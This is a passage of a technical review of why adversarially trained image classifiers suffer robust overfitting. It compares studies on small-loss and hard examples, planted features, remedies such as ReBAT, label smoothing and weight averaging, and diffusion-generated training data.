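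This suggested two possible remedies. Removing the large-loss examples would make the mixture more like that of training without overfitting. Removing the small-loss examples would leave only those on which the attack was still effective. The researchers tried both at ε = 8/255 and found that removing the small-loss examples prevented overfitting, but removing the large-loss examples did not. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under ℓ2 attacks and with a larger network.

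In the two tests, the researchers removed small-loss examples from the start of training but large-loss ones only from about epoch 100, because removing those earlier could make training unstable. The 2023 experiments partly address this difference, since dropping small-loss images only from epoch 100 also made robust overfitting much milder.

Examples with a small loss can still be hard. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so an image can have a loss just under 1.7 while the network still prefers a wrong class. The set of small-loss examples also changes during training, because the training rule ignores an example whenever its current loss is below the threshold and uses it again if the loss rises. The rule therefore limits how closely the network can fit any example, whether it was easy or hard to begin with.

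The 2022 paper makes a more informative comparison, between examples that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped and examples that reached one only afterwards. When the researchers removed each group separately, they found that the second caused most of the robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more robust as training progresses, so attacks on these images become too weak to be useful for training. But the network also could not fit these images at the high learning rate, which makes them good candidates for memorization.

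A smaller training set probably doesn't explain why dropping examples helps. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, and it still overfitted.

### Removing hard examples

Liu and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that fitting hard examples causes robust overfitting. They measure difficulty over a whole training run. If $w_i$ stands for the network's parameters at epoch $i$ of $M$, and $x'_i$ for the image $x$ after an attack on that network, the average loss is

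$$\bar L(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}L(w_i,x'_i,y).$$

An image's difficulty is the share of training images with a lower average loss than its own, with ties counting half. It is close to 0 for the easiest images and close to 1 for the hardest. The ranking depends mainly on the images and the attack, and hardly at all on the architecture or the length of training. On CIFAR-10, the easiest pictures of aeroplanes look very similar to each other, while the hardest ones are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

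Liu and colleagues then trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images, with the same number from each class. With the easiest images, robust test accuracy did not decline during training. With the hardest, it stayed near chance, even when they trained for up to 600 epochs or changed the optimizer. The second result shows that a network can't learn to be robust from hard images alone. It shows less about robust overfitting, in which a network first becomes robust and then loses some of that robustness.

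Their run on the full training set is closer to the usual case. They sorted the images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's average loss. The loss fell fastest for the easiest group early in training, then for the hardest group and a moderately hard one late in training, when robust test error also rose. The timing supports their explanation, but the lower learning rate could also have caused the two late changes separately.

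Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks without the hardest or the easiest images. They ranked images by how often the network misclassified them during training. The table gives the networks' test accuracy, in per cent, after adversarial training on different parts of CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
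|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Removing the 10,000 hardest images improved robust accuracy by 1.56 percentage points, even though it left a fifth less training data. Removing more than about a fifth of the images made the result worse again. The benefit was smaller at lower ε, as one would expect if attacks make hard images harder.

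Ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest images gave a clean accuracy of 77.60 per cent, almost the same as the 78.46 per cent for the 10,000 easiest. The hard images must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new images, but adversarial training can't use them. These patterns fit the description of non-robust features of the correct class.

Lee and colleagues also show that the network learns little that generalizes to hard images. It could classify up to 100 per cent of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack when they were in the training set, but almost none when they were left out. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels hardly changed robust test accuracy, matching the result of the shuffling test in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*.

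### What the theories of hard examples add

Liu and colleagues also study a linear classifier on two overlapping classes. The images come from several groups, and in group $k$ the class averages lie at distance $r_k$ on either side of the midpoint, so a small $r_k$ means that the examples are hard. If the classifier trains only on group $l$, its robust error on data from all groups, with shares $p_k$, is

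$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(\varepsilon-r_k\,g(r_l)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the function $g$ increases with $r_l$. Training on harder examples therefore gives a higher error. Suppose there is one group of test images, and $r_k\,g(r_l)$ is 2 after training on easy examples and 1 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the errors are 2.3 and 15.9 per cent. At ε = 1, they are 15.9 and 50.0 per cent.

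Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the gap grows with ε only up to a point, although they state that it keeps growing. At ε = 3, the errors are 84.1 and 97.7 per cent, and the gap is back to its original size. The result helps explain why hard examples do more damage under a moderate attack than in ordinary training. However, it compares separate classifiers after training, so it doesn't show one network getting worse over time.

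For non-linear models, they derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Once the network fits its training examples well, the bound rises with the difficulty of the examples and with ε. They could not calculate the constant for a ResNet-18, so they estimated an upper limit on it. At ε = 8/255, this limit was 39 times as high after training on the hardest 10,000 images as after training on the easiest. The actual constant may be lower than the limit, so a high limit doesn't prove that a network is sensitive.

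In Lee and colleagues' model, normal examples have a robust feature with mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $\eta$ is larger than ε. Hard examples instead have a "memorization feature", whose mean is $\eta y$ in training images but smaller than ε in new ones, so the attacker can reverse it at test time but not during training. This is very close to Wang and colleagues' definition of a falsely memorized feature, and again it involves no features of another class.

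One of their theorems states that adding $n$ hard examples to $m$ normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal test images. In their formula, though, the attacker changes only the robust feature, and the loss depends on the classifier having a constant bias towards one class. Without that bias, $n$ has no effect. The conclusion is easier to defend if the attacker can also add the memorization feature to normal images. With the weights from their model and no bias, robust accuracy would then be

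$$\Phi\!\left(\eta-\varepsilon-\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{m}\right).$$

For $\eta=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is 84.1 per cent without hard examples and 77.3 per cent when they make up a fifth of the training set. The model's behaviour follows mostly from its assumptions about hard examples, so the CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Can small-loss and hard examples both be to blame?

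The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things at different times.

| Study | Measure | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | Loss under attack, compared with fixed values | At the current stage of training |
| Liu and colleagues | Rank by average loss under attack | Over the whole run |
| Lee and colleagues | Rank by number of mistakes | Over the whole run |

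Suppose an image has a loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.75, so Liu and colleagues would probably rank it among the harder images, but Yu and colleagues would call it a small-loss example at epoch 150. An image with a loss of 0.5 throughout would also be a small-loss example at epoch 150, but it would rank as easy. The finding that most of the harm comes from images that reach a small loss only after the cut points to images like the first rather than the second.

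Both findings can therefore hold if robust overfitting happens when the network closely fits images that it found hard before the cut. Removing small-loss examples prevents this because the network stops fitting each image once its loss falls to the threshold. Removing hard examples prevents it by taking those images away before the network can closely fit them. The replacement experiment in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, where more unlearnable images led to more robust overfitting, is consistent with this explanation.

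If hard images cause robust overfitting, removing large-loss examples at epoch 100 should have made it much milder, but Yu and colleagues found that it didn't. The loss at a single point in training may be a poor guide to which images the network will later memorize, especially while training steps are large. Moderately hard images may also be enough to cause overfitting. Liu and colleagues saw the loss of such a group fall quickly late in training, and removing only the examples with the very largest losses would leave that group in the training set. The gain of 1.56 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the hardest fifth of the images causes only part of the overfitting.

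Combining the measures in one experiment would help. After ranking the images by difficulty in a first run, one could train a second network while preventing it from fitting the hard half below a loss of 1.7, then train a third with the same limit on the easy half instead. If fitting hard images causes the overfitting, the second network should overfit much less than the third. If the cause is that attacks have become too weak, as Yu and colleagues suggest, limiting the easy half should help too.

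Even a clear result would not show what goes wrong inside the network. Fitting a hard image might make the network learn a false mapping, store meaningless detail or suppress the shared features that *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* describes.

### Collapse caused by planted features

Research on catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step adversarial training, has gone further in controlling the features themselves. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered the collapse by planting a known pattern in each image:

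$$\tilde x = x+\beta\,v(y).$$

Each class $y$ has its own pattern $v(y)$ of broad light and dark areas, with values of +1 and −1. The number β sets the pattern's strength, which the researchers could compare directly with ε.

The experiments used single-step training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images causes no collapse. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and its robustness hardly changed. When β was much larger, the network could classify attacked images from the patterns alone. When the two were about equal, robust accuracy dropped to zero. The same happened on other image datasets, with a larger network and under ℓ2 attacks.

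The researchers then swapped the patterns between classes in the test images to see which features the network was using. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, it used both the pattern and the original picture until about epoch 8, then collapsed and relied on the pattern alone. A network trained in the ordinary way also relied on the pattern alone, while one trained with multi-step PGD kept using both and did not collapse.

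They attribute the collapse to an interaction between features. A pattern of intermediate strength isn't enough to resist attacks, so the network has to combine it with features of the original picture. This increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. A single-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it stops finding harmful perturbations, and the network can then return to using the easy pattern. When the researchers first removed from each picture everything that overlapped with the planted patterns, curvature stayed low and none of their settings caused a collapse.

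After the collapse, the single-step perturbations no longer resembled the planted patterns, even though the network relied almost entirely on those patterns. So when an attack fails, its perturbations can lack useful features that the network still relies on. This matters less for robust overfitting, where multi-step attacks still work.

The planted features belong to the correct class, like those that Wang and colleagues added, but this design separates the possible causes much better. The researchers knew exactly what they had planted, could vary its strength, and put it in the test images too. They could also remove its interaction with the picture without changing anything else.

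A similar design could test for false mappings. Researchers would add a pattern for each class, at strength 4/255, to both training and test images, then run standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255 well past the cut in the learning rate. That ε is just large enough for an attacker to replace a dog's pattern with a cat's. They would then strengthen the cat pattern in new pictures of cats and test the best and final checkpoints on them. If the final network had learned to link an unusually strong cat pattern with "dog", it should misclassify more of these cats as dogs than the best checkpoint does. There would be no particular reason to expect this increase if the network had only memorized individual training images.

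## What the remedies for robust overfitting show about its cause

Several methods now stop robust overfitting almost completely on CIFAR-10. Their designers usually cite this success as evidence for their explanation of the overfitting, but most of the rival explanations also predict that most of these methods will work.

The oldest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint and discards the rest of the run. Rice and colleagues found that it matched the gains from nearly all improvements to adversarial training proposed by 2020. Early stopping reveals little about the cause because it only avoids the stage of training when overfitting happens, whereas later methods let training run to the end.

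Wang and colleagues compared several remedies in 2023. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. They chose the best checkpoint using a weaker attack on held-out images, so the final checkpoint can score slightly higher.

| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 84.67 |
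| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 84.94 |
| Soft labels from the network's own past predictions | 50.12 | 49.09 | 82.59 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.82 | 49.37 | 84.48 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09 | 49.85 | 80.62 |
| Weight averaging with CutMix | 49.67 | 49.59 | 80.30 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 81.91 |

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should count. If $S$ means that a remedy works, the odds between explanations $A$ and $B$ change as follows:

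$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}.$$

Suppose the remedy had a 90 per cent chance of working if explanation $A$ were true and an 80 per cent chance if $B$ were true. Its success would then shift the odds towards $A$ by a factor of only 1.125. With chances of 80 and 20 per cent, the factor would be 4. However well a remedy works, its success is therefore evidence for one explanation over the other only if success was more likely under that explanation.

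### ReBAT and its ingredients

ReBAT follows from the idea that learning-rate decay makes the trainer too strong for the attacker. It cuts the learning rate by a factor of 1.5 instead of 10, and soon after the first cut it adds a term to the loss:

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\Vert\,f_\varphi(x')\big),\qquad \varphi\leftarrow\gamma\varphi+(1-\gamma)\theta.$$

Here $x'$ is an attacked training image and $L$ is the usual loss. The parameters $\varphi$ are a running average of the network's past parameters $\theta$, with $\gamma=0.999$. The Kullback–Leibler term penalizes the network when its output probabilities differ from those of the averaged network. The average changes slowly, so the network can't quickly become confident about an image it recently got wrong. For this network on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

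They also tested the ingredients separately. All four runs below use averaged parameters, and the figures are again robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Learning rate divided by | Extra loss term | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| 10 | Yes | 50.56 | 48.98 |
| 1.5 | No | 50.81 | 50.58 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 51.13 | 51.22 |

ReBAT's milder learning-rate cut alone removes nearly all of the decline in robust accuracy. Its extra loss term matters much more after a tenfold cut, where the researchers had to give it a far larger weight. ReBAT's success is therefore mostly further evidence that overfitting depends on the size of the cut. False mappings, memorized labels and lost features can all explain that dependence.

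ReBAT also fits the training images less closely. At epoch 200, robust accuracy on the training images was more than 80 per cent with standard adversarial training and about 65 per cent with ReBAT. The gaps between training and test robustness were about 35 and 9 percentage points respectively. If fitting attacked images too closely causes the harm, preventing that fit will prevent it, whatever the network would otherwise have learned from the images.

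Wang and colleagues found that, under standard training, early mistakes of one class for another on training images predicted later mistakes in the opposite direction on test images. Under ReBAT, this correlation stayed weak, which they interpret as a sign that the network learned no false mappings. But the correlation concerns changes in test errors after the learning-rate cut, and a network that hardly overfits should show few such changes of any kind.

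### Soft labels and distillation

In the 2023 comparison, robust accuracy fell much less with two methods that use soft labels than with standard training, where it fell by 5.20 points. It fell by 1.03 points with a method that trains the network partly on a running average of its own earlier predictions. It fell by 0.45 points with a method that combines weight averaging with distillation from two teachers, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially.

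All the main explanations predict this. A label that gives an attacked image of a dog some probability of being a cat weakens the false link between cat features and "dog", describes an ambiguous image more accurately, and lets the network keep features that cats and dogs share.

Label smoothing is a better test because it softens labels without indicating which other class an image resembles. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues gave the correct class a probability of 91 per cent and each of the other nine classes 1 per cent. When they smoothed only the labels of the hardest images, robust accuracy rose about as much as when they removed those images. Smoothing the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy.

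For an image of a cat-like dog, these labels assign no more probability to "cat" than to "truck", so they can't teach the network which features the classes share. The benefit must come from training toward lower confidence on hard images. This best fits the explanation that robust overfitting comes from memorizing unsuitable labels. Lower target confidence could also make false mappings less useful in training, but the false-mapping account gives no clear reason why smoothing the labels of easy images would do harm.

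*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* supports the same conclusion. The table shows how many of the 50,000 training images all ten ResNet-18 networks classified correctly under attack, and how many all ten misclassified, using each network's best checkpoint. The uncertain teacher's students barely overfitted, while students of the confident teacher, which was the more robust of the two, overfitted badly.

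| Training | All ten correct | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 25,927 | 8,360 |
| Distillation, confident teacher | 26,323 | 8,047 |
| Distillation, uncertain teacher | 34,007 | 10,464 |

The uncertain teacher increased both the number of images the students consistently learned and the number they consistently failed on. The confident teacher had little effect. Soft labels seem to help when they allow a network to leave the hardest images unlearned, and a teacher that is confident about those images removes the benefit.

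### Weight averaging and flat minima

Averaging a network's parameters over training improves robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints but doesn't stop the decline between them. In the 2023 comparison, averaging increased the decline from 5.20 to 6.06 points, because an average of deteriorating networks deteriorates too. Methods that use averaging have small declines mainly because of other techniques they include, such as soft labels or CutMix.

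Adversarial weight perturbation stops most of the decline in robust accuracy. It applies the idea behind sharpness-aware minimization to attacked images and so favours flat minima, where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.24 points with PreActResNet-18 and didn't fall at all with the larger WideResNet-34-10.

The result fits Xu and Zhang's theory, in which growing curvature raises the bound on the adversarial loss. But a network probably needs finely tuned parameters either to memorize individual images or to learn an intricate false mapping, so a penalty on sharpness would discourage both. Wang and colleagues found that their extra loss term also made the loss flatter, and they interpreted this as a sign of weaker memorization. Flatness could equally be the reason the network memorizes less, or a by-product of fitting the training images less closely.

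### Stronger attacks after the decay

The explanations differ more on the runs in which Wang and colleagues used a stronger training attack after the decay. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these networks, which used averaged parameters. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training ε after the decay | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|
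| 8/255 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 84.94 |
| 10/255 | 50.89 | 46.13 | 82.48 |
| 12/255 | 50.99 | 47.66 | 80.25 |
| 14/255 | 50.28 | 48.53 | 76.70 |
| 16/255 | 49.58 | 48.53 | 73.11 |

The final network's robust accuracy rose by 4.70 points when the perturbation size increased from 8/255 to 16/255. It should have fallen if robust overfitting simply grew with the amount of misleading features, because a stronger attack can add more cat features to a picture still labeled "dog". Implicit label noise doesn't easily explain the rise either, since a larger perturbation makes the original label less suitable.

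Wang and colleagues argue that misleading features do harm only if the network fits them, and that a stronger attack makes them too hard to fit. In a made-up example, an attack at 8/255 adds 10 units of cat features to training images of dogs and the network fits 70 per cent of them, so it learns 7 units of false information. At 16/255, the attack adds 20 units but the network fits only 20 per cent, so it learns 4.

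This answer is reasonable, and defenders of the label-noise account can give it too. But it makes both accounts harder to test, because each is now compatible with a stronger attack making overfitting either worse or milder. A definite prediction would require measuring how much the network fits. One could compare networks that resist their own training attacks on the same share of training images. The network trained with the stronger attack should then have learned more false information and made more of the reverse errors between classes.

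The result is harder to reconcile with the view that robust overfitting comes from losing features that several classes share. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a stronger attack pushes the network harder to drop such features. The explanation for milder overfitting under very strong attacks was that the network never learns many shared features. But here the network trained at 8/255 for 100 epochs before the attack became stronger, so it had time to learn them. Losing them faster should have hurt the final checkpoint, unless the stronger attack had some benefit that outweighed the loss.

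The improvement may have a simpler explanation. A network trained at 16/255 and tested at 8/255 could lose robustness to the stronger attack while still resisting the weaker one, so the table may understate the overfitting. Testing each network at its own training ε as well would reveal any such loss.

The order of the attacks matters too. Other researchers had gradually strengthened a weak attack to 8/255, but this hardly improves accuracy under AutoAttack. Their schedules end with the standard attack at the stage when overfitting usually occurs. ReBAT++, which combines ReBAT with an attack of 10/255 after the decay, ended with a robust accuracy of 51.39 per cent, only 0.17 points above plain ReBAT, and its clean accuracy was about 3 points lower.

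### Image augmentation

CutMix replaces part of one training image with part of another and usually mixes their labels in the same proportion. Combined with weight averaging, it reduced the fall in robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18 to 0.08 points. The combination was less effective on WideResNet-34-10, where robust accuracy still fell from 55.11 to 53.60 per cent. Data augmentation alone has mostly failed to prevent robust overfitting.

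Wang and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation corrupts the fine, local patterns that often serve as non-robust features. But it also makes memorization harder, because the network doesn't train on exactly the same picture again, and CutMix softens the labels. Any of these effects could explain why strong augmentation helps. The larger network's decline shows that varied copies of the same 50,000 photographs are not always enough to prevent robust overfitting.

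### Generated training images

Adding training data is a better way to distinguish memorization of individual examples from learning a general false rule. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated new images of each CIFAR-10 class with a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, so the method needed no new photographs. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

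| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust, best (%) | Robust, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The decline shrank steadily as generated images were added and disappeared at about 500,000. Training accuracy fell as the dataset grew, while test accuracy rose. Every run used weight averaging and slightly smoothed labels, but these weren't enough to prevent a 9.08-point decline in the run without generated images.

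Every epoch contained 50,000 images, for example 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated ones, so the extra images did not mean more training. The attack perturbed every image, so the network still trained on many dogs with added cat features and the label "dog". If it were learning a general rule that cat features mean "dog", new dogs should have taught it that rule just as well as old ones, and the decline should have continued. Memorizing particular pictures, however, should have become much harder with more pictures to memorize. The disappearance of the decline therefore favours memorization over a general false mapping.

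Defenders of the false-mapping explanation can reply that the network learns a false mapping only when few training images contradict it. With half a million more images, the network has to map cat features to "cat" for many more cats, so a false mapping raises the training loss more than it lowers it. But then the false mapping would itself be a kind of memorization that depends on having few images.

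Repetition alone can't be the cause either. In their longest run, Wang, Pang and colleagues used 20 million generated images for 2,400 epochs, with 10,000 originals in each epoch. The network trained on each original about 480 times on average, yet its robust accuracy was 67.31 per cent at the best checkpoint and 67.30 per cent at the end. Without generated images, robust accuracy began to fall after fewer than 100 passes. Robust overfitting seems to depend instead on whether the network can fit most of the images it trains on.

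The generated images may also have more suitable labels. For the set of one million, the researchers generated five million and kept those that an ordinary classifier scored highest for each class. They skipped this selection for the larger sets, and overfitting still did not return. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) cites evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Adding them may therefore lower the share of hard images as well as increase the total number. Adding only hard generated images would separate the two effects.

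Huang and colleagues also measured how many principal components of a network's internal representation are needed to keep 99 per cent of its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the number was 14 for standard adversarial training and 11 with generated images. This result doesn't support the idea that more data helps by preserving a wider range of features, but it doesn't rule that idea out, because several features can lie along one component.

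Once generated images have removed the decline, other remedies add little benefit. With one million generated images, none of five stronger augmentation methods beat simple cropping and flipping, and CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35 to 62.81 per cent. One would expect this if augmentation and extra data both work by making the training set harder to memorize.

### Larger datasets and models since 2023

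A larger network doesn't cure robust overfitting by itself. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the larger WideResNet-34-10 lost more robustness than PreActResNet-18. This is hard to explain with the theory in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, because there are far fewer images that the larger network can't learn robustly. Perhaps it memorizes those images more completely.

Larger models do well with enough data. Huang and colleagues call training on generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. A vision transformer trained on 50 million of them reached 71.31 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 72.03 per cent when the researchers also trained it to match the diffusion model's internal representations. Their best result on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 was 56.42 per cent. These figures show that robustness has kept improving with scale, but they don't measure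 the change between the best and final checkpoints.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that more training images reduced both clean and robust test error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. However, the perturbations were only a twentieth as large as the class signal, and robust overfitting is usually mild under weak attacks.

Robust overfitting still occurs at larger scale. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on more generated data for ImageNet. The loss began to oscillate, which led to adversarial overfitting, and they had to change the training to control it. Their method reached 71.54 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An oscillating loss suggests unstable training more than the gradual memorization seen on CIFAR-10, so overfitting in very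 large runs may have a different cause.

If each image appears only once, a network can't improve its training accuracy by memorizing images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used enough generated images to train this way. A decline in robust test accuracy during such a run would be strong evidence for a cause other than memorizing repeated images.

Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether generated training images resemble the benchmark's test images so closely that they inflate robustness scores. If some are near copies of test images, memorizing them would improve test accuracy, and the decline could vanish even though the network was still memorizing. Comparing the best and final checkpoints on test images with no close match in the generated set would show how much generated data reduces the decline without the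 help of near copies.
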